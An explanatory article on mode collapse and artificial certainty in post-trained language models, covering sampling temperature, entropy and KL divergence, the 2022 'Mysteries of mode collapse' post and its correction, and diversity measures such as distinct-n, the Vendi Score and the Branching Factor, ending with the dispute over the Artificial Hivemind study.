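# Mode collapse and artificial certainty in language model outputs: how they are measured and how they affect evaluation

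## What are mode collapse and artificial certainty?

Mode collapse and artificial certainty are two faults in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving one kind of answer to a prompt that has many good ones. Artificial certainty means that a model's answers become more uniform or more confident without becoming better informed. Both tend to appear after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They are easy to mistake for success because a model that has stopped making mistakes also gives less varied and more confident answers.

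### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the answer a user sees is one sample from that distribution.

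Two settings change how the software draws. Temperature, written $T$, raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If "yes" has a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises "yes" to 94% and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 67%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling with $p$ at 0.9 keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, discards the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Lowering the temperature can make any model repetitive, so a report of collapse is hard to interpret unless it gives the temperature.

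The distribution itself comes from training. Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, whose probabilities imitate the variety of that text. Everything that developers do to it afterwards is post-training, and the result is an aligned model (a conventional name, which implies nothing about whether the model's values are good). Post-training has several possible stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers that people have written or selected.
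- Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards puts a test in the place of human taste. A program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, or whether a piece of code runs as it should, and training reinforces whatever passed.

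### Entropy, KL divergence and log loss

Three quantities from information theory describe what post-training does to a distribution. We can define all three using a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. Heads carries 0.32 bits of surprise and tails 2.32. Entropy is the average surprise of a draw:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

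This coin has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Now let a forecaster who does not know the coin put a probability on each toss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over many tosses. Nobody can get it below the coin's own entropy in the long run. The excess over that floor is the KL divergence, the extra bits that the forecaster pays on average for using the distribution $q$ when $p$ is true:

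$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

| Forecast for heads | Entropy of the forecast | Average log loss | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1.34 bits | 0.62 bits |

From the first row to the second, the forecaster has learned something, and both entropy and log loss fall. From the second to the third, entropy falls much further but log loss nearly doubles, so the forecaster at 99% has a higher log loss than the one who claims to know nothing. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these two changes because it depends only on the forecast, not on the coin.

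### Two different faults

The "mode" of a distribution is its most common value. Researchers first used "mode collapse" for image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture, no matter how varied their training images were. A language model shows mode collapse when its outputs for a prompt concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer even though other good ones exist. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has not collapsed, because there is no other correct answer.

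*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists some odder symptoms, such as models that steer poems towards rhyme when the user has asked for none. It also suggests, plausibly, that developers have tolerated the fault because the default answer often gets better and the loss of variety is only visible across a large collection of outputs.

The literature has no settled name for the second fault. "Artificial certainty" is a working term here for a fall in output entropy, or a rise in confidence, without a matching gain in information about the right answer. The step from 80% to 99% in the coin example is one case.

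The two often occur together but neither implies the other. A model that tells the same joke on every request has collapsed, yet it has claimed nothing false and is not overconfident about anything. Another model might explain a wrong date for a battle in a hundred differently worded paragraphs, all of them sure of it. Its wording has plenty of entropy and its mistake has none. (How much entropy a model has therefore depends on what one counts as a different answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure diversity.)

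Consistent answers are also not necessarily right. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides model errors into consistent errors (bias) and inconsistent ones (variance). In tests on reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer. So even heavily post-trained models do not always repeat the same error.

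A third term, "model collapse" with an l, is often confused with these two. It refers to the degradation that some people expect when developers train new models on text that older models generated. Mode collapse is a property of a model's outputs, and it can occur in a model that has never been trained on machine-written text. The essay *you are not immune to mode collapse* uses "mode collapse" for both phenomena. Whether model collapse will happen is in dispute. *no model collapse*, another page on Branwen's site, argues against it, partly on the grounds that media on the internet were never "natural" and that the predicted decline has not arrived. The two phenomena are related because a developer who trains a new model on ChatGPT's outputs can pass on ChatGPT's narrowness.

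### The 2022 post

The term entered the discussion of language models in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared two models that OpenAI offered to developers: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. Both models are long obsolete, but the post's observations shaped the later debate.

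When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 returned nearly identical paragraphs saying that the question has no single answer. The probabilities of individual tokens were often above 99%. The base model's replies to the same prompt varied widely. This first example is weaker than it looks, though. A commenter who measured the opening words found that about 36% of replies said there was no simple answer, while roughly half said plainly that bugs are real. Another reader reproduced the 36% figure and remarked that the post had made it seem closer to 90%. Adding a request to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of straightforward replies above 95%.

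Janus asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The probabilities from davinci, the base model, were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt was reworded, text-davinci-002's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates them should be somewhat biased. Janus therefore tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. Its distribution became relatively flat, and flatter than davinci's, only when the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter. The model could therefore still spread probability evenly after post-training, at least in that format.

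An obvious response is that post-training has merely lowered the temperature, and that users can turn it back up. Janus tried. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the output soon broke down into word salad, while up to that point it still followed the same template. Some invented but realistic numbers show why. Let the template's next token have 99% of the probability, let ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and let 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At temperature 1.4 the template still has 91% and the sensible alternatives 6.5%. At 1.9 the template has 39%, the sensible alternatives 10%, and nonsense 51%. There are so many bad tokens that a higher temperature brings them in before it does the good ones much good. (*Generative AI mode collapse* also reports that temperature stops being useful, but puts this down to "flattened logits", logits being the raw scores behind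 the probabilities. That sits badly with tokens at 99%, which are a sign of very steep scores.)

Janus also found what the post calls attractors. When Janus replaced a few words in the middle of the answer about bugs and let the model continue at temperature 0, the model usually accommodated the change and then returned to the same ending. After one fairly drastic edit, a clause about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the final sentence was word for word the same as before. Janus found no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperature. Not every prompt produced them in text-davinci-002 either. Questions and instructions were the most likely to, while some other prompts gave varied results much like the base model's.

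### The correction, and what RLHF had to do with it

The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". Within two weeks, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, changed the title and put a correction at the top. OpenAI's documentation later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The observations still held, but RLHF was no longer a direct explanation for them. It may have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those were trained with RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs may have reproduced their behavior.

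In March 2023, a follow-up post from Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, for mode collapse. On the original number prompt, this model did not collapse onto 97. Across four number prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and on another prompt, tested separately, it had the lowest. The post also retested a comic story about a lawyer acting for a Google chatbot. It had struck janus as especially strange that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out just as the story got going. The older davinci model did the same in six of ten attempts. But those attempts used a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's outputs, so they are better evidence that the ending was unsurprising than that the two models behave alike.

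The follow-up found no strong reason to think RLHF causes more mode collapse than ordinary fine-tuning, though its writers said they were not fully sure. The evidence supports this conclusion for the next token after "the integer is", but much less so for whole texts, as one critic pointed out in reply. *Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts an anecdote from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, about a model that his colleagues had accidentally pushed too far towards positive sentiment. Whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party. The entropy at each token could have been normal, in which case measuring one token at a time would miss the collapse.

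### When is low entropy a fault?

Christiano also replied in the post's comments, with an objection more fundamental than which training method was to blame. He argued that an assistant should do what the user asked as well as it can, not sample from possible worlds. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability for it is 80%, the intended behaviour is to answer "probably" every time. A model that imitates the spread of human opinion would instead answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%.

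The coin's arithmetic also applies here. The imitator's answers have an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the constant answer "probably" has an entropy of zero. This complete loss of variety is an improvement for a user who asks once, because "probably" conveys all of the model's information in one word. The imitator would give that user a flat "yes" or "no", which would match the truth only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The user could recover the 80% only by asking many times and counting the answers.

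Christiano did not think text-davinci-002 was competent enough to answer "probably" every time, as in his example, and expected it to answer "yes" every time instead. That answer is right 80% of the time, more often than the imitator's, but a user who takes it at face value, as something like 99%, is in the bottom row of the table and would have lost less by assuming nothing. Both constant answers have zero entropy, so they can be distinguished only by comparing them with the truth, not by any measure of variety.

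He also granted that users sometimes want the entropy itself, for instance to pick a favourite from several drafts or to take a majority vote over many attempts at a problem. Requests for random numbers are another such case, because a word like "probably" can't make up for the missing variety. If the model always replies 97, that is as good as any other number for someone who asks once, but useless to someone who needs a hundred random numbers.

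## How is the diversity of a model's outputs measured?

To measure diversity, researchers send a model the same prompt $K$ times, collect the outputs $o_1, \dots, o_K$ and compute a score for the set. Some scores compare words and others compare meanings or claims, so they can give different results. For example, a hundred differently worded paragraphs that all give the same wrong date for a battle would count as diverse if the score compares words, but not if it compares the dates.

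Several examples here come from an experiment in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which used four scores side by side. The experiment drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, on 15 tasks ranging from school maths to story writing.

### Comparing words

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. If a set of outputs contains $T$ n-grams in total, of which $U$ are different from each other, then

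$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{U}{T}$$

"The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Long answers score lower than short ones even if they are just as varied, because common words repeat and the number of different words grows more slowly than the total.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is an attempt to correct for this. It divides $U$ by the number of different n-grams one would expect from $T$ random draws, all equally likely, from a vocabulary of size $V$:

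$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right)}$$

Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over $n$ from 1 to 5. EAD corrects for length less than it appears to. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 990 different ones, so the denominator is almost equal to $T$ and EAD is almost equal to distinct-n. The adjustment matters much only at something like 100,000 tokens, where the expected number is about 43,000. Some length bias also remains because real text isn't a uniform draw. For example, "the" turns up every few words.

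Self-BLEU uses a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts, and self-BLEU treats each output as the text and all the others as its references:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{BLEU}\left(o_i, \{o_j : j \neq i\}\right), \qquad \text{BLEU} = b \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the text's n-grams that also appear in the references, and $b$ is a penalty for texts that are too short. A high self-BLEU means that the outputs are alike. Self-BLEU tends to rise with $K$ because each additional output adds n-grams that the others can match.

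All of these scores depend only on the words. "The bill will pass" and "the bill will not pass" therefore count as nearly identical, while "we begin at noon" and "the meeting starts at twelve" count as two different answers.

### Comparing meanings and claims

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is then usually the mean distance over all pairs of outputs, with $\mathbf{e}_i$ the vector of output $i$:

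$$D_{\text{emb}} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\right)$$

A mean embedding distance near 0 means that all outputs have about the same embedding. This measure handles paraphrase well but negation badly, since a sentence and its denial are about the same subject and often get similar vectors. The distance also has no natural unit, so nobody can tell from a mean of 0.2 how many different answers there were.

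An entailment classifier is better suited to negation. Given two sentences, it estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, average the result over both directions to get a similarity $s_{ij}$, and compute

$$D_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(1 - s_{ij}\right)$$

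A natural language inference (NLI) classifier judges whether the outputs imply or contradict each other. The score is 0 if all outputs imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other more than they imply each other. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, it compares the outputs' first sentences, then their second sentences, and so on. An extra sentence at the start of one answer can therefore cause all its later sentences to be compared with the wrong ones.

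The more serious problem is that mistakes also contradict each other. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the experimenters suppressed that reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 93% to 75% and the contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while the embedding distance stayed at about 0.05. They interpreted the extra disagreement as a variety of wrong answers. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, they could not tell whether the model's contradictions reflected a range of viewpoints or incoherence.

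### Counting answers that a reader would find different

A user mostly cares whether a second answer adds anything to the first. The benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025) tries to measure that directly. It treats two answers as different only if someone who has read one would still gain something from reading the other. Its creators labelled 1,100 pairs of answers on this basis, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, and trained a classifier that sorts a model's answers into equivalence classes. If $c_i$ is the class of answer $i$, the main score is the number of different classes:

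$$\text{distinct}_k = \left|\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}\right|$$

The test samples ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) says that 100 of the prompts are hand-picked and 1,000 come from real conversations with chatbots. Despite its name, the test is unrelated to distinct-n.

A model could score ten out of ten with ten different bad answers, so there is also a utility score. It adds up the quality $u_i$ of each answer, as estimated by a reward model, but only if the answer belongs to a new class:

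$$\text{utility}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.8^{\,i-1}\, u_i \cdot [\,c_i \text{ is new}\,]$$

The factor of 0.8, which *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes as user patience, makes each answer count for 20% less than the one before. If every answer has a quality of 1, a model that gives ten different answers scores 4.46 and a model that gives the same answer ten times scores 1.

The accuracy of the classes depends on the classifier, which was trained on open-ended requests. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) needed a new classifier for maths solutions. Counting the classes also ignores how often the model gives each answer.

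### The effective number

Suppose a user asks for a name for a dog and there are four equally good ones. A model that gives each with a probability of 25% has an entropy of 2 bits. After post-training, it gives the first name 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. Its entropy is now

$$0.85 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.85} + 3 \times 0.05 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

The effective number of answers is two to the power of the entropy. It is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Here it fell from $2^2 = 4$ to $2^{0.85} \approx 1.8$, although the model can still produce all four names.

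A count of different answers can hide much of this collapse when there are many samples. In ten draws, the even model produces 3.8 different names on average and the narrowed one 2.2, but in a hundred draws both produce about 4.

The measure comes from ecology, where the question is how many species a forest has if nearly all its trees are beeches. Ecologists use a whole family of effective numbers, the Hill numbers, with a setting $q$ for how little the rare species count:

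$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

At $q = 0$ the Hill number is the number of distinct answers, and as $q$ approaches 1 it becomes two to the power of the entropy. For the narrowed model, it is 4 at $q = 0$, 1.8 at $q = 1$ and 1.4 at $q = 2$. The value at $q = 0$ is more useful to a user who wants the rare answers to be available at all, and the values at $q = 1$ and $q = 2$ are more useful to a user who will ask only two or three times.

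### The Vendi Score

The effective number needs a list of separate answers with a probability for each. Free text rarely comes that way: two stories can be 70% alike. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng extend the idea to such cases. Their score starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of outputs, with 1 on the diagonal, and divides every entry by the number of outputs. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix (the amounts of spread along its independent directions) are never negative, provided the similarity function is a suitable one such as the cosine, and they add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of the probabilities:

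$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

This is the same quantity as before, with natural logarithms and $\exp$ in place of bits and powers of two. For three outputs of which two are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the matrix is

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 2/3, 1/3 and 0, because the two identical outputs share one direction, which has twice the weight of the third output's. The entropy is 0.92 bits and the Vendi Score is 1.89, which equals the effective number of answers for a model that gives one answer two thirds of the time and another one third. If the third output were half similar to the other two, the score would fall to 1.67.

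The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to $K$, when all are completely dissimilar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of $v$ is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar samples. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions for the other Hill numbers, which again let users choose how much weight to give rare outputs.

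It can separate cases that a mean distance cannot. Take sixteen outputs that form two unrelated groups of eight identical texts. Their mean pairwise distance is 0.53. Sixteen outputs that all differ from each other by 0.53 have the same mean, but the Vendi Score is 2 in the first case and 7.7 in the second. (The price is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of outputs, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes. That is no obstacle with sixteen answers but is one with a hundred thousand.)

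Although the Vendi Score is described as an "effective number", it is not a literal count of different outputs. On story prompts, the final Think model has an average Vendi Score of 2.6 and a mean embedding distance of 0.20. This does not show that it wrote only two or three different stories. Sixteen stories spaced evenly at that distance would score about 2.7, so the result could come from sixteen different stories that the embedding model places close together. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their Vendi Score reuses the embedding similarities and so does not independently confirm the embedding distance.

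### The Branching Factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing as the model writes. At each step, a model chooses between possible next tokens, so its possible outputs form a branching tree. The Branching Factor is the effective number of branches per step. For outputs $Y$ of $N$ tokens in response to a prompt $x$, with the entropy $H$ in natural logarithms,

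$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

They are explicit that this is a known quantity, the exponential of the entropy per token, under a more intuitive name.

Computing the entropy over all possible texts is infeasible, so the estimate uses 50 sampled outputs per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For a short output, it uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over every step. For a long output, that takes too much memory, so it uses the average surprise (negative log-probability) of the tokens the model drew. The two averages converge as a text gets longer, and the remaining error is small after about 20 tokens. Averaging over the 50 outputs and taking the exponential gives a value for each prompt, and these values are then averaged over prompts.

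In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, the Branching Factor drops as the output gets longer. This happens in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. To find out why, they replaced the start of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The Branching Factor jumped and then began to fall again, generally in both kinds of model. So the decline comes mostly from the model conditioning on its own growing output. Post-training lowers the Branching Factor throughout the output and makes its early decline steeper.

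In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the aligned models' Branching Factor is typically two to five times lower than the base models'. The gap is widest at the start of the output, where the Branching Factor can fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the aligned one. Post-training affected the Branching Factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The reduction was smallest in OLMo-2. In a separate set of models from the RLHFlow project, the Branching Factor for story writing fell from 4.05 in the base model to about 2.2 after preference training, with most of the drop in the first stage. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, DeepSeek's reasoning models, built on Llama, have an even lower Branching Factor than ordinary aligned models, including when both are measured at the same position in the output.

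These numbers help explain why sampling settings matter less for aligned models, which have so few plausible next tokens that top-p has little to discard. On MMLU's science questions, switching from temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 to unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 cut the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of its aligned counterpart only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The paper's summary gives the loss for aligned models as below 10%, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost nearly 20% of its score.

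A Branching Factor of 1.2 still allows many different outputs. Over 100 tokens, it amounts to $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million, equally likely texts. These could all have the same meaning, because the measure counts token sequences regardless of meaning. (Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, groups outputs by meaning for this reason.) The Branching Factor is also an average, so it doesn't show which steps offer more options. For two-token outputs, a model with two equally likely options at each step has a Branching Factor of 2, and so does a model with four at the first step and only one at the second.

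Raw values are not comparable between model families, because each family splits text into tokens differently. The ratio of a base model's value to that of its aligned version avoids this problem, because the two models share a vocabulary.

### One prompt, many prompts, many models

The experiments on Olmo and Llama score each prompt separately and then average over prompts. That says nothing about sameness across prompts. The model in Christiano's wedding anecdote might have given perfectly varied accounts of the party. To detect this, one has to pool outputs from different prompts. Entropy splits the pooled variety into two parts:

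$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of all outputs together, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy within a prompt. Their difference, the mutual information, is the number of bits an output carries about which prompt produced it. A model that always answers "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy correctly has no variety within a prompt and one bit across the two. A model that steers its outputs toward weddings whatever the prompt has too little mutual information. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Robert Kirk and colleagues found earlier that RLHF reduces variety both within and across prompts.

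The equation also holds with models in place of prompts. If two models each have one joke, and the jokes differ, there is no variety within either model but one bit between them. If both models choose evenly between the same two jokes, there is one bit within each model and none between them. Someone who asks several chatbots for a second opinion needs variety between models, which can't be measured by scoring a single model. The Artificial Hivemind study of 2025 compares models in this way. Such comparisons are hard to interpret without a null baseline.

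### What else moves the scores

Temperature affects how large the collapse appears as well as how varied the outputs are. At temperature 0.6, the even distribution over four dog names keeps its effective number of 4, while the narrowed distribution gives its most likely name 97% and drops from an effective number of 1.8 to 1.2 (assuming that each name is a single token). This widens the difference between them, but with long texts a low temperature can shrink it. When Yang and colleagues measured the Branching Factor at temperature 0.6 on MMLU's science questions, Llama-3-70B scored 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28, because the low temperature had removed most of the base model's options too.

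Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the base model are 1.0 and 0.7. When they compared the two settings on the base model, its embedding distance was 11% lower at theirs, its EAD 18% lower and its contradiction score 3% lower. These differences are small beside the drop of more than 60% in embedding distance between the base and final models. But the 11% is not the effect of temperature alone, because they also used a higher top-p, which tends to increase diversity, while a lower temperature tends to reduce it.

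Every score that estimates a count or an entropy depends on the number of samples. A Vendi Score from 16 outputs cannot exceed 16, even if the model can give a thousand unrelated answers. The entropy estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64, because small samples miss rare outputs. Yang and colleagues advise treating their absolute entropy values as lower bounds. Mean pairwise distance does not have this bias, though more samples still make it steadier.

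The choice of embedding or other measure can change the size of an effect considerably. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the experimenters compared only correct programs, in three ways. Think kept 33% of the base model's variety when measured with a general-purpose text embedding, 42% with an embedding made for code, and 64% with a direct comparison of the programs' structure. All three measures show a loss, but it ranges from about one third to two thirds.

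Karouzos and colleagues argue that answer length does not explain their results, because tasks with answers of similar length differ greatly in diversity. GSM8K answers average 137 words and TruthfulQA answers 142, but their embedding distances are 0.13 and 0.26. However, this compares tasks, with lengths averaged over all models. Differences in length between the base and aligned models could still affect the comparison between those models, which matters most.

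### When words and meanings move in opposite directions

The scores for the Olmo 3 base model and the final Think model on four tasks show how far apart the measures can be:

| Task | EAD (words) | Embedding distance | Contradiction score | Vendi Score (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 1.16 → 1.12 | 6.9 → 2.6 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 1.09 → 1.04 | 4.6 → 1.6 |
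| News summaries (XSum) | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 | 1.09 → 0.89 | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 1.08 → 0.70 | 2.1 → 1.3 |

On stories and contested values, variety more than triples by one measure and falls by more than 60% by another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to aligned models expressing the same content in varied words, an explanation that fits the numbers.

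The rise in EAD may have a second cause. EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 outputs, so it falls when a model repeats itself within one answer as well as when the answers resemble each other. For example, the outputs "rain rain rain rain" and "war war war war" have nothing in common, but only two of their eight words are different, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.25. "A storm came quickly" and "rain arrived very soon" get a distinct-1 of 1 because they repeat no words, even though they say much the same thing. Base models are prone to repeating themselves within an answer at low temperatures. If many of Olmo's base stories did this, part of the rise in EAD reflects better writing within each story rather than more variety between stories. Self-BLEU would be a better check because it compares each answer only with the others.

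## How alike are the answers of current models, and compared with what?

Current language models give very similar answers even when a prompt has many good ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported high similarity scores for more than 70 models. But a score of 0.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with a null baseline, the score expected without collapse. Most of the debate about the study concerns that baseline.

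### The Artificial Hivemind study

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to select 26,070 open-ended queries that allow several valid answers, such as requests for a joke about electric vehicles or a short poem about watching a sunset. The similarity tests use 100 of these queries, and each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The similarity of two answers is the cosine between their embeddings from an OpenAI model.

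The study averages the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the fifty answers a model gives to a query. For the 25 models on which the paper concentrates, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and query, and 0.9 in 44%. Rewording the query changed little. In a separate test with 30 queries and 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to a query and its paraphrases.

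Answers from two different models were nearly as close, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The paper also writes these values as 71% and 82%, but a cosine is not a percentage of shared words or ideas. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a social media page, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

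Some of the queries leave little room for variety. The dataset's examples of open-ended queries include requests to paraphrase a sentence about an internet domain and to find a different way to say "Fingers crossed that everything goes well". Any two correct paraphrases mean almost the same thing, so a good model's answers should score high on similarity. Jiang and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 queries. The majority considered 89% of the queries open-ended, but about 19% of the ratings put the number of reasonable answers below three.

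They also compared the ratings with the similarities. Queries for which at least one rater saw more than twenty possible answers had an average similarity of 0.800, and the rest had 0.837. They take this to suggest that models do not necessarily give more varied answers when a query allows more of them. But the ratings may be too noisy to settle this, because raters often disagreed widely about the same query, and one rater out of three was enough to put it in the more open group.

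### How many metaphors for time?

The paper's main illustration plots answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", 50 from each of 25 models. Jiang and colleagues drew it using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most, here two. They reported that the answers form "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

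In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new answers from 15 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also analysed 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. These are not the exact answers behind the plot, so this analysis tests the claim about two clusters on similar data rather than the plot itself.

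The two plotted directions account for only 35% of the variation in the new answers and 18% in the shared ones. A plot that leaves out most of the variation can make the answers look simpler than they are, so Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering algorithms on vectors with many more dimensions. The algorithms found 31, 11 and 14 clusters in the new answers, and 42, 5 and 4 in the shared ones.

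This evidence is weaker than it looks because cluster counts depend on the number of answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues cut the shared data down to 750 answers, the size of their own set, the three algorithms found 16 to 18, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3 clusters. Two of the three methods therefore came close to the original description. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring clusters merging in the embeddings, not to a real collapse onto two ideas. They also acknowledge that the method with the highest counts can split data with many dimensions into too many clusters.

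A more direct test is to read the answers and note what each compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that wrote none of the answers, to do this for nearly all of them. Some answers contain several metaphors, so the shares of answers using each metaphor add up to more than 100%.

| Time compared to | New answers (15 models) | Shared answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
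| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

As a check, another copy of the model labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the earlier ones for all 100 of the new answers and 98 of the shared ones. This doesn't replace checking by human readers, but the presence of a river is easy to judge.

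The river is the dominant metaphor, followed by a long tail of others, of which the weaver is a small part. The tail depends heavily on a few models that answer with a list. In the new data, 132 answers from five models offer several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons occur only in these lists. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85% use the river, and the effective number of metaphors is 1.86. In the shared data, one model's brainstorming lists supply more than a third of all the comparisons. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.1 to 2.05.

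Two equally common metaphors would have an effective number of 2. The corrected description therefore implies, if anything, less variety than the original one, at least for this prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not dispute the concentration. They care about the tail because it means models already produce other metaphors without any change to their training, so a different prompt might bring out more of them.

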